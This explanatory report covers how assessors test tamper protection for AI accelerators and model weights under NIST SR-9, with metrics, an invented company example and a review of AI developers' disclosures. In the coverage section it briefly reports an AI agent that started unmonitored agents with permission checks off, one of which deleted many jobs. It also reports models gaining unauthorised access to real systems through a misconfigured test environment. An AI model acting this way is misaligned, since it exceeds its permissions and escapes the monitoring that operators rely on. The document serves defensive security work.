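SP 800-53A, the companion to NIST's control catalogue, contains a procedure for assessing each control (NIST, 2022). NIST published the current revision in January 2022 and patched it in November 2023. For SR-9 and SR-9(1), each a single sentence, the assessor decides whether the organisation does what the control requires.

The assessor can examine documents, interview people, and test processes and mechanisms. *800-53a*, a set of online notes on the guide, describes testing as exercising something under specified conditions and comparing the result with what was expected. The table's middle column condenses the lists in grokify's copy of the procedures, and the last column applies them to an AI cluster.

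| Method | What NIST lists | What to look for in an AI cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Examine | Supply-chain and acquisition policies, tamper protection procedures, programme and tool documentation, contracts, service agreements and the system security plan; for SR-9(1), also life-cycle documents and agreements with other organisations | Whether the plan covers every part from chip to released weights, and whether contracts oblige vendors to do what the plan assumes |
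| Interview | Staff responsible for tamper protection, information security and supply-chain risk; for SR-9(1), also staff responsible for acquisition and the life cycle | Whether a receiving technician knows what to do about a broken seal, and whether the chip and model teams agree on who handles an attack that involves both |
| Test | The processes for running the programme and the mechanisms that support it | Whether a server refuses an altered model, and whether the key server rejects an unregistered accelerator |

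These lists are only suggestions. The assessor also chooses the depth of the work (basic, focused or comprehensive) and its coverage (how many devices, people and documents it includes). The organisation should agree on both beforehand, because a quick look at five servers and a thorough test of 500 can lead to the same finding.

Most of the listed documents describe what the organisation intends to do. The lists do not include inspection records, alarm logs or reports of attempted break-ins, though a catch-all entry for other relevant records lets the assessor ask for them. All the suggested interviews are with the organisation's own staff, so an assessor who follows the list will not interview the chip designer.

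### How a weak programme can pass

Suppose a company puts a numbered seal on every server and writes a plan. The assessor reads the plan, interviews a manager who knows it well, and checks 20 servers, finding that their seal numbers match the company's list. The company passes because SR-9 sets no minimum strength for tamper protection.

But perhaps nobody looks at the seals between annual assessments, and the servers load model files without checking them. An intruder could then alter a server in January and go unnoticed until the next assessment, or indefinitely if they replaced the seal well.

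NIST (2021) cautioned in the draft of the guide that assessments are not about checklists, pass/fail results or paperwork.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Assessing security requirements for specified information (ITSP.10.171-01)* sets a more demanding objective, which is that controls should be robust and broad enough to address the threat actors the organisation has identified. The guide covers only the confidentiality of certain information held outside government, but any organisation can apply the idea. It can state which attackers the controls must resist, and how strongly, in its system security plan, which is already on the assessor's list.

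For purchased hardware, the contract can set a testable standard for tamper resistance. NIST control SA-4 requires contracts to include "strength of mechanism requirements", which NIST explains as including resistance to tampering, bypass and direct attack. For example, a requirement that an enclosure keep a skilled team with $50,000 of equipment away from the keys for two hours is much easier to assess than a promise to "employ tamper protection".

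### Evidence that the protection works

#### Planted alterations

The most direct test is to plant altered devices and files and count how many the staff find. An assessor might solder a dead component to a new server, change one number in a copy of a checkpoint, or sign a genuine model with an account that the company's policy does not accept. Few people should know about the exercise, but one of them needs a complete list of the planted items so that none stays in service afterwards.

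An alteration should count as found only if staff act on the alarm, because dismissing the alarm leaves the alteration in place. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes an example from outside tamper protection in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Its reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use for longer than they should have been.

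A perfect score on a small test doesn't show that inspectors find every alteration. Inspectors who find only 74% of alterations have about a 5% chance of finding all 10 that an assessor plants in a test. With 30 planted alterations, inspectors who find 90% have about the same chance of a perfect score. The test also covers only the alterations that the assessor thought of.

#### Attempts to break in

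For enclosures and alarmed racks, the organisation can hire an outside team and give it spare devices to practise on. The team should record when the alarm sounded as well as when it reached the secrets. If the protection relies on guards, it works only when

time to reach the secrets − time of the alarm > guards' response time

Suppose the team needs 40 minutes to reach the secrets and the guards need 12 minutes to respond. If the alarm sounds after 5 minutes, the guards arrive with 23 minutes to spare, but if it sounds after 35 minutes, they arrive 7 minutes too late. In the second case, a more sensitive alarm would help more than extra guards. If the enclosure erases its keys automatically, the team should instead try to recover keys or weights after the erasure.

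#### Time to detection

Assessors can also use planted alterations to measure how long detection takes, because they know when each one began. The results must include the alterations that nobody found. If staff find eight of ten within an hour but have not found the other two after 30 days, the report should give both figures, because an average detection time for the eight alone would make the programme look better than it is.

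#### Coverage

Two other measures are the share of devices with a current attestation and the share of model loads that the servers verified. Both need a total from an independent source, such as purchase records or the system that schedules jobs. If the attestation system supplies its own total, a device that nobody enrolled will not count as missing.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's commentary on the company's report, describes a case in which activity escaped monitoring. An AI agent working on a sensitive cluster started other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many jobs. None of the agents was monitored, so staff learned about them only from the deletion.

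Averages can also hide gaps. According to the same commentary, Anthropic monitored every completion in one category of internal traffic but only 0.2% in another, and all the cyber incidents that led it to raise a risk rating occurred in the second category. An organisation should therefore report verified loads separately for training, evaluation and customer service.

Finally, staff need proof that each check is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes filters that did not run on one group of platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* explains that the setting that disabled the filters also disabled the log of what they would have flagged. The absence of warnings therefore looked normal. A signature check could fail in the same way as these content filters. A simple precaution is to send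 every check a known bad file each day and raise an alarm if the file passes.

### An invented example: 1,000 accelerators and one model

This example uses a hypothetical company that trains one language model and keeps its weights secret. The company owns 1,000 accelerators in 125 servers, which it keeps in a hall rented from a data-centre operator. A cloud provider stores its backups. The company's head of security has authority over the whole plan, and the table lists the person responsible for each row. The last column shows whether the company controls what the row covers or depends on someone else for it.

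| Stage | Asset | Mechanism | Evidence | Owner | Response to a failure | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Accelerator | Tamper protection in the chip's specification | Specification agreed before tapeout | Hardware buyer | Choose another product or add outside protection | Vendor |
| | Model | Second reviewer for training code | Attempt to merge an unreviewed change | Research engineering lead | Remove the change and review the author's other work | Company |
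| Design | Accelerator | Restricted access to design files; no lookalike cells | Independent laboratory's findings | Hardware buyer, through the contract | Require a correction before manufacture | Vendor |
| | Model | Signed manifest of data and settings | Altered file planted in a test dataset | Data lead | Block the run and restore the data | Company |
| Manufacturing | Accelerator | Private keys generated on the chip | Count of signed identities against good chips | Hardware buyer, through the contract | Revoke unexplained identities | Vendor |
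| | Model | Signed chain of checkpoints | Checkpoint swapped during a test run | Training lead | Return to the last good checkpoint | Company |
| Acquisition | Accelerator | Contract with required strength and right to test | Signed contract and vendor's test results | Hardware buyer | Refuse the order | Company |
| | Model | Approved hashes for outside packages | Attempt to install an altered package | Platform lead | Reject the package and search for other copies | Company |
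| Delivery | Accelerator | Seals, custody record and signed parts list | Share of planted alterations found | Receiving manager | Quarantine and inspect the whole delivery | Vendor and carrier |
| | Model | Signed release manifest | Altered copy sent to a test server | Release manager | Delete the copy and send another | Company |
| Integration | Accelerator | Acceptance tests and registration | Attempt to obtain keys with an unregistered device | Cluster manager | Withhold keys | Company |
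| | Model | Check of the complete package at load | Share of loads verified, by type of use | Model-serving lead | Refuse to load | Company |
| Operations and maintenance | Accelerator | Attestation, alarmed racks and escorted repairs | Current attestations and an outside break-in attempt | Cluster manager | Isolate the server and erase its keys | Data-centre operator, for racks and guards |
| | Model | Repeated hashing of weights in memory | Time to detect a planted change | Model-serving lead | Remove the server and trace its answers | Company |
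| Disposal | Accelerator | Erasure and removal from the key server's list | Attempt to obtain keys with a retired device | Asset manager | Keep the device until the fault is fixed | Company |
| | Model | Destruction of keys for old checkpoints | Attempt to decrypt a retired backup | Storage lead | Find and destroy the remaining keys | Cloud provider, for stored copies |

The company controls 10 of the 16 rows. If it rented the accelerators from a cloud provider, it would lose control of their integration and disposal, leaving eight. It could still test some of the results, such as attestation, but would need the provider's evidence for the rest. SA-11, a control on developer testing, helps by requiring a product's developer to assess it after the design stage and produce evidence of the results.

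Suppose the first year produces these results:

| Measure | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Altered servers found on delivery | 7 of 10 | Too few trials for a precise rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93% |
| Altered files blocked at load | 30 of 30 | Reliable against the kinds of change tested |
| Changes in memory detected | 4 of 5 within an hour; 1 not found in 30 days | At least one server may be missing from the checks |
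| Accelerators with a current attestation | 950 of 960 enrolled | 95% of the 1,000 purchased, not the 99% that the attestation system shows |
| Loads verified | 9,990 of 10,000 for customers; 120 of 200 for evaluation | The overall rate of 99% hides a rate of 60% in evaluation |
| Break-in attempt on a rack | Guards arrived 4 minutes after the team reached a server | The rack does not stop this team |

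An assessor could still find that the company meets SR-9, since it has a programme, but the measures show what to fix. The most urgent problem is the evaluation team's 80 unverified loads, which could have included an altered model and so made the test results misleading. The 40 accelerators that nobody enrolled may be spares, and the key server will not give them keys, but the company should still find them. For the rack, the company could add a sensor that reacts sooner or have the servers erase their keys when the alarm sounds.

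### Does compliance get in the way?

The main objection to organising tamper protection around a control catalogue is that engineers spend time collecting documents for an assessor when they could be fitting sensors. Managers may also stop investing once they have passed the assessment, and GAO's 2008 audit found similar complacency on one weapons project.

Anthropic's experience gives the objection some support. Earlier versions of its safety policy listed required security controls, but Anthropic dropped the lists because it found them "overly rigid". In April 2026, it decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences and began a company-wide effort to strengthen them. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set its own strict criteria for each team to meet before returning to its previous work. A company can therefore set demanding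 targets without a public catalogue.

One argument for a shared catalogue is that it makes vendors' duties enforceable. A laboratory cannot order a chip designer's staff to protect their design files, but it can put the duty in a contract. Thiergart and colleagues tie each security feature they require in an accelerator to a numbered NIST control, so both sides can look up what the number means. Control SR-3(3) requires the main contractor to pass the terms on to its subcontractors, and SR-6 requires the buyer to review its suppliers. If several laboratories use the same numbers, a vendor can prepare one set of evidence for all of them.

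AI developers already use contracts in this way. Anthropic requires vendors that host its data or infrastructure to have a documented security programme, undergo independent audits and hold recognised certifications. Its public description of these terms does not mention tamper protection.

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven US security regimes in other industries, such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts. They concluded that, besides written requirements, an effective regime needs capable leadership, verification and enforcement, and that weakness in any of these leads to more gaps in security. They also warned that overly strict rules could hold back innovation and keep out small firms. These comparisons are qualitative and do not measure how many attacks each regime prevented.

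The reply works only if, besides citing SR-9, the contract specifies the attacker, the required strength, the test and the penalty for failing it. The objection is much weaker if the assessor relies on planted alterations and break-in attempts, because preparing for the assessment then improves the protection. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) takes a compatible approach. It recommends controls according to an AI system's particular risks and is not meant to replace compliance frameworks.

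### What AI developers have disclosed

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten notable controls that protect model weights. They include limits on outgoing data, a second employee's approval for access to weights, a list of software allowed on staff devices, and central monitoring for unusual activity. Most are designed to prevent theft, although the approval rule and the software list would also hinder someone trying to alter a model. None of the ten is a seal, sensor or enclosure for accelerators, even though physical and supply-chain attacks are among the six categories Anthropic considers.

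Anthropic says the protections are not meant to stop state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, or sophisticated insiders. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists the same ten controls, and Anthropic's position is that no frontier developer can yet stop state attackers of this kind. The company redacted caveats on six of the ten controls.

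Later that month, Anthropic acknowledged that its cyber evaluations had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after an outside evaluator's environment was mistakenly left connected to the internet. Although this was a containment failure rather than tampering, it shows the danger of trusting a setting that nobody has tested.

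The closest thing to tamper detection in these disclosures is a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. The reason given in Anthropic's *Previous goals* is that very capable attackers might break in and modify a model after training, to sabotage the company's work or use the model for their own ends. By October, Anthropic was running the prototype on customer-facing systems. It had also begun signing all the text that passes between its models and other internal systems, which exposed one extremely rare and harmless error. Catching a real error is better evidence than a policy document, but a single harmless case does not show how well the system would detect a deliberate change. The prototype also would not detect a backdoor already present in the approved weights.

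Physical protection is less advanced. A related project tested how Anthropic's work would run under extreme security, but the company put little effort into the corresponding physical controls because it prioritised other work. In October, it added data-centre physical security and platform security to a set of goals due by July 2027, as it builds more of its own data centres.

#### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

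Google DeepMind's public framework also concentrates on theft. Google DeepMind (2025) described security measures as a way to stop unauthorised people from copying weights out of its systems. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. According to the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new version raises the standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The analysis criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

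OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development as well as at release for models that reach its "Critical" threshold. An internal group recommends the safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to isolated test environments, paused development work outside them and began strengthening the encryption of its weights. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* adds that the company paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it improved its safeguards. Encryption and isolation would make tampering harder, but these announcements do not include test results.

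Companies have good reasons to keep some defences secret, so they may have more tamper protection than they disclose, and outsiders cannot tell from a redacted report. An independent evaluator with access to the full version could check, and publish the share of planted alterations the company found without revealing how it found them. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators and plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support evaluators' access and protect their independence.
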